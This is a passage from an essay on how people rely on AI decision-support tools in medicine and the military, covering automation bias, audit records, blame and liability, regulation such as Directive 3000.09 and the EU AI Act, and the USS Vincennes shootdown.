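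Professionals responded differently in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. So the procedure reduced reliance without making it better calibrated. Surprisingly, it didn't slow them down.

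That result may not carry over to every task. A radiologist has to look at the image anyway, but a planning officer who must draft her own course of action before opening the software's version loses most of the time the software was supposed to save. She could instead write down the two or three facts the plan depends on, which takes a few minutes. No published study seems to have tested this with military staff.

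### Training with failures and inserted test cases

An instructor can tell trainees that a system sometimes fails, or let them experience a failure. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared these methods in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, using a simulated control system and 24 students. Students who experienced failures in training checked the system's later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only told about them, though still not completely. The training fits into an existing simulator course, so it need not slow down operations. But a study of 24 students is weak evidence of how professionals would respond, or of how long the caution lasts once the system has been right for several months.

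Airport security software called threat image projection is meant to keep screeners alert for objects they would otherwise almost never see. While they work, it inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then reveals that the item was artificial. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. Later work by Wolfe's group found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when they were rare, and that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped volunteers find rare targets.

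Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenge part of this account in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. When they let people correct a hasty answer, the extra misses largely disappeared, which suggests that some people had pressed the "nothing there" button out of habit. An undo button would be a simpler remedy for that than inserted cases. These experiments tested how people search for objects, not how they check a computer's advice, so inserting wrong recommendations may not work as well.

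A unit can easily limit the time it spends on test cases with planted errors. If it replaced 1 recommendation in 50 with a test case, these would take up about 2 per cent of its reviewing time. Keeping the test cases safe is harder. A false target must never reach a unit that can fire, and a false diagnosis must never reach a patient's notes, so the software would have to reveal and remove each test case as soon as the reviewer had answered. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. Revealing which errors were planted, and reporting the system's real error rate separately, might reduce that risk.

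### Practice without the tool

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend training long-haul crews in manual flying, or letting them spend more time on short routes. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off" sessions. None of the three publications tests whether these proposals preserve skill.

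The Polish result is a reason for caution about scheduled practice without AI. After the AI was installed, the doctors still worked without it in 47 per cent of examinations, far more often than any hospital would schedule for practice, yet their unaided detection seemed to fall. If the fall was real, time without the tool was not enough to prevent it. Practice may need feedback, for example from a supervisor who reviews the recording and points out what the doctor missed.

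Practising without AI on real cases could also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. By that estimate, a hospital that switched the software off for 100 of its 1,000 examinations would find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients than if it had left the software on. The difference would be smaller if AI helps less in routine practice, as many observational studies have found. Practising on a simulator avoids this harm but takes staff away from patients.

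Armed forces may find such practice easier to impose. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that they have unusual control over the users of their systems through training, doctrine and testing. But they don't want people to exercise every skill. In Kahn's example, US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18, because the flight computer handles the launch more safely. A force therefore has to decide which abilities it needs when the software fails, and practise those.

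### Records that would show whether reliance is calibrated

Organisations can accept the same share of AI recommendations and get very different results. The table compares two invented hospitals whose staff review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 873 of 900 (97%) | 819 of 900 (91%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 of 100 (30%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
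| All recommendations accepted | 903 | 903 |
| Correct final decisions | 943 | 835 |

Staff at both hospitals accept 90.3 per cent of the software's advice. Accepting all of it would give 900 correct answers. Staff at Hospital A get more than 900 right, and staff at Hospital B get fewer.

For each case, the log needs to record the advice as the person saw it, including any confidence score and the software version, along with the final decision and the time spent on it. For at least a sample of cases, it should also record the person's own answer from before they saw the advice, because without it nobody can tell whether they followed the advice or already agreed with it.

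Somebody must then find out the correct answer in a random sample of cases, including some where staff accepted the system's advice. A hospital that investigates only overrides will miss the wrong advice that its doctors accepted. It also needs a specialist to search a sample of scans for which the system gave no alert, because when the system misses something, there is no recommendation to review. A commander could have analysts do the same with drone footage in which the software marked nothing.

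These checks take a lot of work because a good system rarely gives wrong advice. If 95 per cent of recommendations are right, an organisation has to verify about 2,000 to find 100 wrong ones. Inserting cases with known errors takes less work, but a small number of cases gives an imprecise estimate. If a staff catches 14 of 20 inserted errors, its measured detection rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 48 to 85 per cent. If it catches 140 of 200, the interval narrows to between 63 and 76 per cent. Commanders often can't establish the truth about a target after a strike, so they would have to get much of their evidence from such tests in exercises.

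Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, which would reveal a decline in unaided skill even if results with the tool stayed high. But staff may behave differently if they think their superiors will use the audit records to assign blame.

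## Who answers for a decision made with AI advice

People who expect to be blamed for a mistake have a reason to follow or reject advice regardless of whether it is right. The strength of that reason depends on who can hold them to account and for what.

Suppose Maven mislabels a lorry as a missile launcher. An analyst confirms the label, a commander approves a strike, and it kills the driver. A court, the army and the public could each hold someone responsible, but on different grounds.

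| Form of accountability | What it usually depends on | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | For compensation, carelessness or a breach of the law; for a serious crime, intent or knowledge as well | Damages, a fine or prison |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime that their commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Conviction of the commander |
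| Professional discipline | The person fell short of the standards of the job | A reprimand, or loss of a post or licence |
| Moral blame | The person could have known better and acted differently | Guilt, or loss of reputation |

If the analyst honestly believed that the lorry was a launcher, a prosecution for attacking civilians would probably fail, because that crime requires intent. Without a crime by a subordinate, the legal doctrine of command responsibility doesn't apply. The army could still remove the commander for running a careless targeting process, and the state could owe compensation if the attack broke the law. Officers also use "command responsibility" more loosely, to mean that a commander answers for everything the unit does. Generals who promise that AI will not replace command responsibility usually mean it in this looser sense.

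In medicine, most legal experts hold the doctor responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, though patients can also sue the hospital. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol also reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors who misused AI.

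### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible for a harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can to some degree foresee and control. A machine that learns may act on rules that its manufacturer did not write and its operator cannot predict. Blaming either of them would then be unfair, and blaming the machine would be pointless.

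Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could fairly bear responsibility for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. Since he thought a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Both philosophers were writing about machines that act by themselves. With decision support, a person approves each decision, which seems to close the gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes this position in its observations on a report it commissioned, published with the report as *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. It holds that individuals and their commanders are responsible for legal judgements and cannot transfer that responsibility to a computer program.

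An approval identifies someone who must answer, but it does not show that this person met Matthias's conditions. An officer who had formal authority, but only a minute per target and a score that nobody could explain, may have had little foresight or control. Blanchard and Bruun's report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), describes two obstacles to tracing responsibility. Investigators may be unable to explain why the software produced an output (the "black box" problem), and many people may have shaped the result (the "many hands" problem). In the Minab case, for example, an uncorrected database, a shrunken civilian-harm team and several approvals all seem to have contributed.

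One answer is to hold people responsible for the earlier decisions that created the risk. A driver who speeds through fog is to blame for hitting a pedestrian, even if he could not have seen the pedestrian in time. Likewise, a commander may be unable to tell which of 1,000 recommendations is wrong, but can know that the staff has no time to check them. Whoever chose to go ahead anyway is responsible for taking that risk. This puts more of the responsibility on the people who set deadlines, cut teams and buy software, who usually outrank the person who clicked "approve".

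The answer does not cover every case. If a system passed honest, thorough tests and then failed in a way nobody could reasonably have expected, perhaps no one is to blame. But the same is true when a well-maintained brake fails, which people usually call an accident. The state or the hospital can still compensate the victims.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame may fall on the wrong person more often than on nobody. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for an automated system's failure despite having had only limited control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

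One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors. Another of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft.

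The operators in these cases did make mistakes, but Elish objects to how people divide the blame. The last person to touch the controls is easier to identify than the person who designed a misleading light or set an impossible workload, perhaps years earlier.

Some professionals expect to be blamed for decisions they make with AI advice. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewers asked doctors about AI tools for psychiatry, such as software that predicts suicide risk. One psychiatrist imagined a case in which a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others were unsure whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable.

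Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that official rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and knowing when to override it. He also found that the policies make faulty or controversial tools seem acceptable, because officials can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. An agency can then adopt a tool that it would have struggled to defend without a reviewer, and blame the reviewer when the tool fails.

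Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting a tool, it would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it.

His first claim is too strong for some tasks. People identifying birds corrected the software well enough to outperform it, and West Point cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft less often than civilians did. But both results come from tests, which he proposes, so an agency whose staff can catch the software's mistakes should be able to show this by testing them.

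### A threshold set by blame

Blame also affects decisions before anything goes wrong. Suppose that software recommends one of two options, such as striking or holding fire. Let q be the chance, in the officer's own opinion, that the advice is right. Let F be the penalty she expects for following wrong advice, and O the penalty for overriding advice that was right. Her expected penalty is (1 − q) × F if she follows the advice and q × O if she overrides it. An officer who cares only about protecting herself therefore follows the advice when

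q > F / (F + O).

With equal penalties, she follows advice she thinks is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty for a wrong override is three times the penalty for wrongly following advice (O = 3F), the threshold falls to 25 per cent, and she follows advice she thinks is only 26 per cent likely to be right. If her estimates are accurate, following the advice in 100 such cases will lead to about 74 mistakes, while overriding it would lead to about 26. If the penalty for wrongly following advice is three times the penalty for a wrong override (F = 3O), the threshold rises to 75 per cent, and she rejects advice she thinks is 74 per cent likely to be right.

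She judged the software's accuracy correctly in both cases, though an observer might diagnose automation bias in the first and algorithm aversion in the second. Better training on the software's accuracy would therefore not change either threshold, and her superiors would have to change the penalties instead.

Unequal penalties can be appropriate, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. But penalties distort decisions when they are not proportional to the harm each mistake does.

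Official penalties can be fair and still have this effect, because an organisation can punish only the errors it discovers. A wrong override may come to light when the dismissed launcher fires the next day, while a lorry destroyed in enemy territory may remain in the records as a launcher. If the army punishes both mistakes equally but discovers half of the wrong overrides and only a tenth of the wrong strikes, the expected penalty for a wrong override is five times that for a wrong strike, which lowers the threshold to about 17 per cent.

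### Advice as a reference point

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) build a fuller mathematical model of the same problem. Their decision-maker cares about the outcome, as the organisation does, but suffers an extra penalty for mistakes that go against the software's recommendation. They give two possible reasons for this penalty. Such a mistake can trigger an audit, a lawsuit or public anger. People may also treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel a loss more keenly when following it would have prevented the loss.

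Suppose a doctor can order a test or send the patient home, and that an unnecessary test causes a loss of 1 and a missed disease a loss of 4. The doctor should send the patient home if the chance of disease is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. Now suppose the software recommends the test, and the doctor would suffer an extra loss of 5 for rejecting that recommendation and missing the disease. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10 per cent. The recommendation may properly change the doctor's estimate of the risk, but it also lowers the risk the doctor will accept. Patients with a risk between 10 and 20 per cent now get a test they would be better off without.

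The main drawback is lost information, because the doctor may have noticed something that the software could not but keep quiet about it to stay safe. The model's simplest example shows how much this can matter. A person and a program each receive a different random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The person learns only whether the program's number is above one half. The paper's formulas imply the following error rates if both kinds of mistake do equal harm.

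| Who decides, and under what penalties | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 25% |
| Program alone | 25% |
| Person with advice, no extra penalty | 12.5% |
| Person with advice, wrong overrides count three times as much | 15.6% |
| Person with advice who never risks an override | 25% |

A threefold penalty for wrongly overriding the AI removes a quarter of the benefit of people and AI working together, and complete deference removes all of it. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that in some settings a recommendation can make decisions worse. The distortion tends to be greatest in uncertain cases, since someone who knows the right answer has no reason to fear overriding the AI.

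One proposal is that software should sometimes withhold its recommendation or answer "don't know", which leaves people free to use their own information in borderline cases. This might work in a clinic where everyone understands what a missing recommendation means, but an analyst looking at a screen full of drone images could easily mistake it for an all-clear.

### Tennis umpires under review

Professional tennis can be used to test whether penalties change real decisions. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Umpires made the first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, but they knew that a large screen might show the whole stadium they were wrong.

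A mistaken "out" call caused more trouble than a mistaken "in" call. If Hawk-Eye showed that a ball called "in" had landed out, the reversal normally settled the point. But a mistaken "out" call had already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players could argue about that too. An umpire who wanted to avoid trouble would therefore call more doubtful balls "in".

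Tennis umpires became more likely to call close balls in after the Hawk-Eye challenge system was introduced. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) compared 109 matches before the system with 589 after it. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could check unchallenged calls as well. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. For balls up to 20 millimetres in, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

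Umpires did not seem to become careless because a machine could correct them. Their error rate on balls within 100 millimetres of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower than before, a difference that could be due to chance. But their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points on the hardest calls, serves within 20 millimetres of the line.

Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the shift towards "in" was smaller and could have been due to chance. But within matches, umpires also became less likely to repeat a kind of mistake after Hawk-Eye overturned it, especially after a wrong "out" call. This is consistent with umpires wanting to avoid disputes, though they may also have learned from the replays.

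The study shows that checking people's decisions can change them. It doesn't test whether people defer to advice, because the umpires received none. Before review was introduced, umpires made about 13.9 mistakes per 100 close calls. With review they made 12.5, and challenges corrected 3.4 of those, leaving 9.0. Almog and colleagues calculate that a forecast based on the umpires' old habits would overstate the value of review if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. A hospital or army that audits its staff with software should expect a similar problem, and needs to measure which errors become more common as well as how many remain.

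### Mock juries and doctors who override AI

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice cases, so doctors have reason to care how ordinary people judge a decision to reject AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories about a doctor who received a treatment recommendation from an AI system. The system recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting one. Rejecting a recommendation of unusual care did not protect the doctor in the same way.

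Courts in some other countries rely on experts instead of lay jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the experiment with US laypeople and added German physicians. They conclude in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that following the advice can reduce liability.

The problem is worse for radiologists because the software's finding stays on record. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that gave more than 1,300 people two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Participants were more likely to find the radiologist liable if AI had detected what the radiologist missed. The researchers warn that this could leave radiologists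 worse off than if they had no AI.

The effect weakened when participants learned how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. That is reasonable, since overriding a tool that often raises false alarms is easier to excuse. A hospital that measures its software's error rates may therefore protect its doctors as well as its patients.

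The order of work also affects how people assign blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. The radiologist read the scan either only after the warning or both before and after it. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7 per cent of participants sided against the radiologist who read the scan once, and 52.9 per cent against the one who read it twice. The comparison figure for a radiologist without AI is 56.3 per cent, but it must come from other participants, because all 282 read a version with AI.

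Both radiologists made the same mistake with the same result, so the second reading counted in their favour only as evidence that they had thought independently. Answering before seeing the AI's answer also made the veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with it, so this practice may both encourage people to override the AI and make their overrides easier to defend.

McLaughlin and Spiess point out that when software raises an alarm, ordering an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but rarely leads to a lawsuit, while dismissing the warning might. A doctor who wants to avoid blame therefore orders the test. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may also be liable for misdiagnosis, so following the software is not a complete defence. It recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the advice, giving a reason other than that the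 software produced it.

Mock jurors read a short case description alone, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The radiology cases also include only warnings that turned out to be right. The main limitation is that these experiments measure blame, not how doctors respond to it. The umpire study measured changes in decisions, but it did not involve advice. A direct test would give professionals the same AI advice under different penalties and count how often they followed it.

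Such a test would be particularly useful for studying soldiers, because the penalties they face are hard to observe. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare*, for example, may have been wary of AI-sourced strikes partly because a deadly mistake would be harder to defend if a machine had suggested the target.

### What humanitarian law asks of a commander

International humanitarian law allows commanders to use software. They must verify targets and consider information from all available sources. Software can help them collect this information, but the ICRC believes that commanders who rely solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target are unlikely to meet their duty to consider all available sources.

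In the ICRC's view, commanders must have time to think and be able to understand an output, challenge it, compare it with another source and disregard it if necessary. The ICRC warns that software may merge several analyses, each of which a person used to check, into one result that the user can only trust or distrust as a whole. It also notes that armies have recognised "tactical patience", or slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

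The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This rule protects an officer who had good reason to rely on a well-tested system. It may also demand more of officers as software improves, because a recent photograph is more likely to count as reasonably available if the system could have displayed it in seconds. The same may happen in medicine. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using an accurate tool once it becomes standard.

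Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions separately requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them. The United States has not ratified the protocol. Blanchard and Bruun say it is unclear how far this requirement covers decision-support software. The ICRC argues that it covers both software built into a weapon platform and software that influences how forces use weapons. On that reading, a program that ranks targets would need a legal review even if it could not fire a weapon.

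### Rules for weapons, and for advice

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Such software does not have to go through the special reviews and tests that the directive requires for weapons. Officers who use it must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

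International talks have a similar gap. Since 2016 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and it was due to report to a conference of the treaty's members in late 2026. Its mandate does not cover software that only advises. The UN General Assembly and a series of summits on responsible military AI have discussed military AI more broadly, but as of June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun found no international forum dedicated to decision support.

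| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons | Delegates already have a decade of work on human control of targeting | The talks cover weapons and avoid focusing on AI, so they could neglect problems specific to AI and uses outside targeting |
| Start a separate process | Room for all military uses, and for lessons from health care and policing | It needs time, money and expertise, and its rules could contradict those for weapons |
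| Take no specific approach | Flexibility | General principles with few detailed safeguards |

Rules could contradict each other because one machine can fall into both categories. The Patriot air-defence system advises its crew in manual mode but engages targets without them in automatic mode. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process, though they think any of the three options is defensible and the choice will depend on political will.

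The European Union has gone furthest in writing human oversight of advisory software into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. High-risk uses include many in health care, policing and essential services. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to December 2027 for most such uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

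The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 can therefore apply to a hospital's diagnostic software but not to a program that ranks targets for an army. Green's objection applies to the systems the Act covers. A supervisor can understand automation bias and still miss the software's mistakes, so a regulator would need to see test results as well as a training certificate and a stop button.

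### New rules or existing duties

People who think existing duties suffice can point out that, under the law of armed conflict, a commander who cannot verify a target must hold fire, whether the suggestion came from an informer, a satellite analyst or a program. New rules for AI would need a definition of AI that could soon be out of date, and they might lead officers to think that using software changes who is responsible. They could also miss the source of the problem. In the Minab case, the wrong label was in a database from the 1980s, which most definitions of AI would exclude. Finally, a government that ignores its present duties may also ignore new ones.

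The case for new rules is that the existing duties are too general. A commander must take feasible precautions, but the duties don't specify how many minutes to spend on each target, what error rate to accept or which records to keep. Each person in a long decision chain can then claim to have acted reasonably. Without a log of what was on the screen, an investigator may be unable to show otherwise.

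Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision support. Commanders would name one accountable person for every engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, the software would keep human-readable logs, and lawyers would have to review the system.

The first two proposals could backfire. Reviewing 1,000 targets at four stages, with ten minutes for each review, would take 667 hours. If commanders added no staff and kept the same deadline, reviewers would have to rush or skip some reviews. The Pentagon's rule would then make the named person a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little chance to prevent. To avoid this, the rule would also have to let that person shorten the list or delay the strikes without being penalised.

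The proposals for logs and legal review are easier to defend, even for someone who believes that command duties already cover everything. Those duties depend on what an officer knew and what checks were feasible, and investigators cannot establish either without a record of the advice, the evidence available and the time spent on the decision.

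## What sets military decisions apart

Much of the evidence about how people use advice comes from hospitals, courts and online experiments. Whether it applies to a military task depends on whether an opponent is trying to deceive the system, how many similar cases there have been, and whether anyone learns the right answer afterwards. It also depends on how much time people have, how much harm a mistake does, how much power rank carries, how much about the tool is secret, and how stable the goal is. Some of these features affect how often a system is right, while others affect whether people can tell when it is wrong or are free to act on their doubts.

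### Learning when to trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuition, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied fire commanders and other experts whose quick judgements were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop reliable intuition only if the cues they observe are dependably linked to what happens next and they have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders largely meet these conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, because people can feel sure even where there is little to learn.

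People learn when to override software by finding out when it was wrong. In an exercise, the organisers know what every vehicle is, so an analyst might learn within weeks that the software confuses launchers with fuel lorries at dusk. In a war, she may approve hundreds of targets without finding out which were launchers.

Biased feedback can be worse than none. Suppose 20 of 100 strikes hit the wrong target, and the army discovers only 2 of these mistakes. It will then record 98 per cent of the strikes as correct, when only 80 per cent were. Staff who learn from those records will trust the software too much, and developers who retrain a model on them will teach it the same mistakes.

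There may also be too few cases to learn from. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a framework for judging military decision-support systems by their scope, their data and how people work with them. CSET warns that combat data are scarce and that deception or sensor placement can skew them. It also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a shell will land, but nobody has a comparable model for predicting whether a battalion will surrender, and some of that uncertainty will remain however good the software becomes.

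### Opponents who adapt

An enemy who learns what a military AI system looks for can hide it or display it somewhere else, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance because a hospital has bought new software.

Suppose a ship's crew sees an unknown aircraft and thinks it equally likely to be an airliner or an attacker. Airliners send a civilian identification code 95 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of attackers send that code, a plane that sends it has a 95 per cent chance of being an airliner (0.95/(0.95 + 0.05)). If attackers start sending it half the time, the chance falls to about 66 per cent (0.95/(0.95 + 0.50)). The ship's receiver reads the code as accurately as before, but the crew can infer much less from it, and a test on data from before the attackers changed their behaviour would not show this.

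Goldfarb and Lindsay expect data and judgement to become attractive targets as armies come to depend on AI. People may sometimes adapt faster than a model. An analyst who hears that the enemy is building wooden decoys can start looking for tyre tracks the same day. But people who expect deception may dismiss genuine information.

### Short deadlines and irreversible harm

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two properties make some accidents almost inevitable. One is interactive complexity, where parts of a system affect each other in ways its operators don't expect and can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little room to pause or try something else. Perrow classed military early-warning systems and nuclear power plants as complex and tightly coupled, but he classed universities and what he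 called military adventures as complex and loosely coupled.

Coupling affects how much harm results from mistakenly relying on software. Somebody can usually redirect the lorry if a supply officer accepts a recommendation that sends tyres to the wrong depot, but when an air-defence crew accepts a wrong classification, the missile may reach the aircraft before anyone reconsiders.

The risk of irreversible harm is normally a reason to wait for more evidence, but a short deadline can make waiting dangerous too. A commander who plans to bomb a fixed building can usually have someone check the target again the next day. A crew warned of an incoming missile can't wait that long, and may reasonably act on a warning it only half believes. Evidence about air defence therefore doesn't automatically apply even to other military decisions, such as planned air strikes.

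Software can change both of Perrow's properties, complexity and coupling. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex, because they will have to manage data and judgement across many tasks. On Perrow's theory, this would produce more unexpected interactions. A platform that passes a target straight from one desk to the next tightens the coupling, because it removes pauses in which somebody might have noticed a mistake.

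### Rank and the right to stop

A junior analyst may doubt the software and still say nothing, because a colonel has already accepted its recommendation. But a strict hierarchy doesn't have to work this way. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), a study of flight operations on US aircraft carriers by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, found that when the deck was busy, decisions moved to whoever had the relevant expertise, and that even the lowest-ranking sailor could halt operations on seeing a danger. Later work on such organisations often cites an incident on the carrier Carl Vinson, in which a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck. Commanders diverted the planes in the air to land bases until the crew found it, and commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

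Researchers in this tradition think that training, backup checks and open reporting can keep even dangerous, tightly coupled systems safe. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared their view with Perrow's, using the history of accidents and near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's.

Unlike a targeting staff, carrier crews also practise day after day in peacetime, launching and recovering aircraft and seeing at once whether each landing went well, so they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. An army could give every analyst the right to halt a strike, but analysts would still lack the same experience of when to use it.

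### Secrecy and changing goals

Independent researchers can often test a hospital's diagnostic software on scans with known results, but they can rarely test a military system in a similar way. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that writing about some of these systems requires "educated guesswork". Officers may know more, but they still depend for error rates on the supplier and their own service, which may both want the system to succeed.

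A change of goal can make software misleading even if its predictions stay as accurate as before. If peace talks begin, for example, a commander who was willing to strike a suspected weapons store at 80 per cent certainty may now require 95 per cent, because a mistake would do more harm. The target list her staff built for the old threshold will contain buildings she should now leave alone, and the staff may be used to approving them. CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what circumstances their staff may use a system, and prepare the staff to adjust its settings as conditions and acceptable risks change.

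### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board, roughly 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what the crew could have seen.

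The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. An operator picked up a brief military identification signal and announced that the plane was an F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the equipment kept checking for signals near the airfield because its range setting changed only when someone moved it by hand.

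Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, showing a steady climb and only a civilian code. But a sailor reported over an internal circuit that it was descending. The officer who advised Captain William Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking the readout on his own console. The officer later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The large displays Rogers relied on couldn't show altitude in real time. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the plane and deciding to fire. The investigators concluded that he might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

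Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to work that out from its data. The inquiry therefore doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. The error was closer to neglect than to algorithm aversion. Navy medical staff suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. The crew had good reason to expect an attack, since Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and intelligence had warned of trouble over the holiday weekend.

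Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have settled the matter alone. Crowe also argued that an attacker might send a civilian code or fly in an airline corridor to disguise itself. Even a crew that read its screens correctly would therefore have had some reason to doubt what they showed.

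*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a later Navy history, explains the report of a descent differently. In that account, Rogers asked about a track number that the computer had reassigned to an American jet, which really was descending. The official investigators found no such mix-up. They thought the sailor might have misread the screen, or that people had mistaken distance figures for altitude figures.

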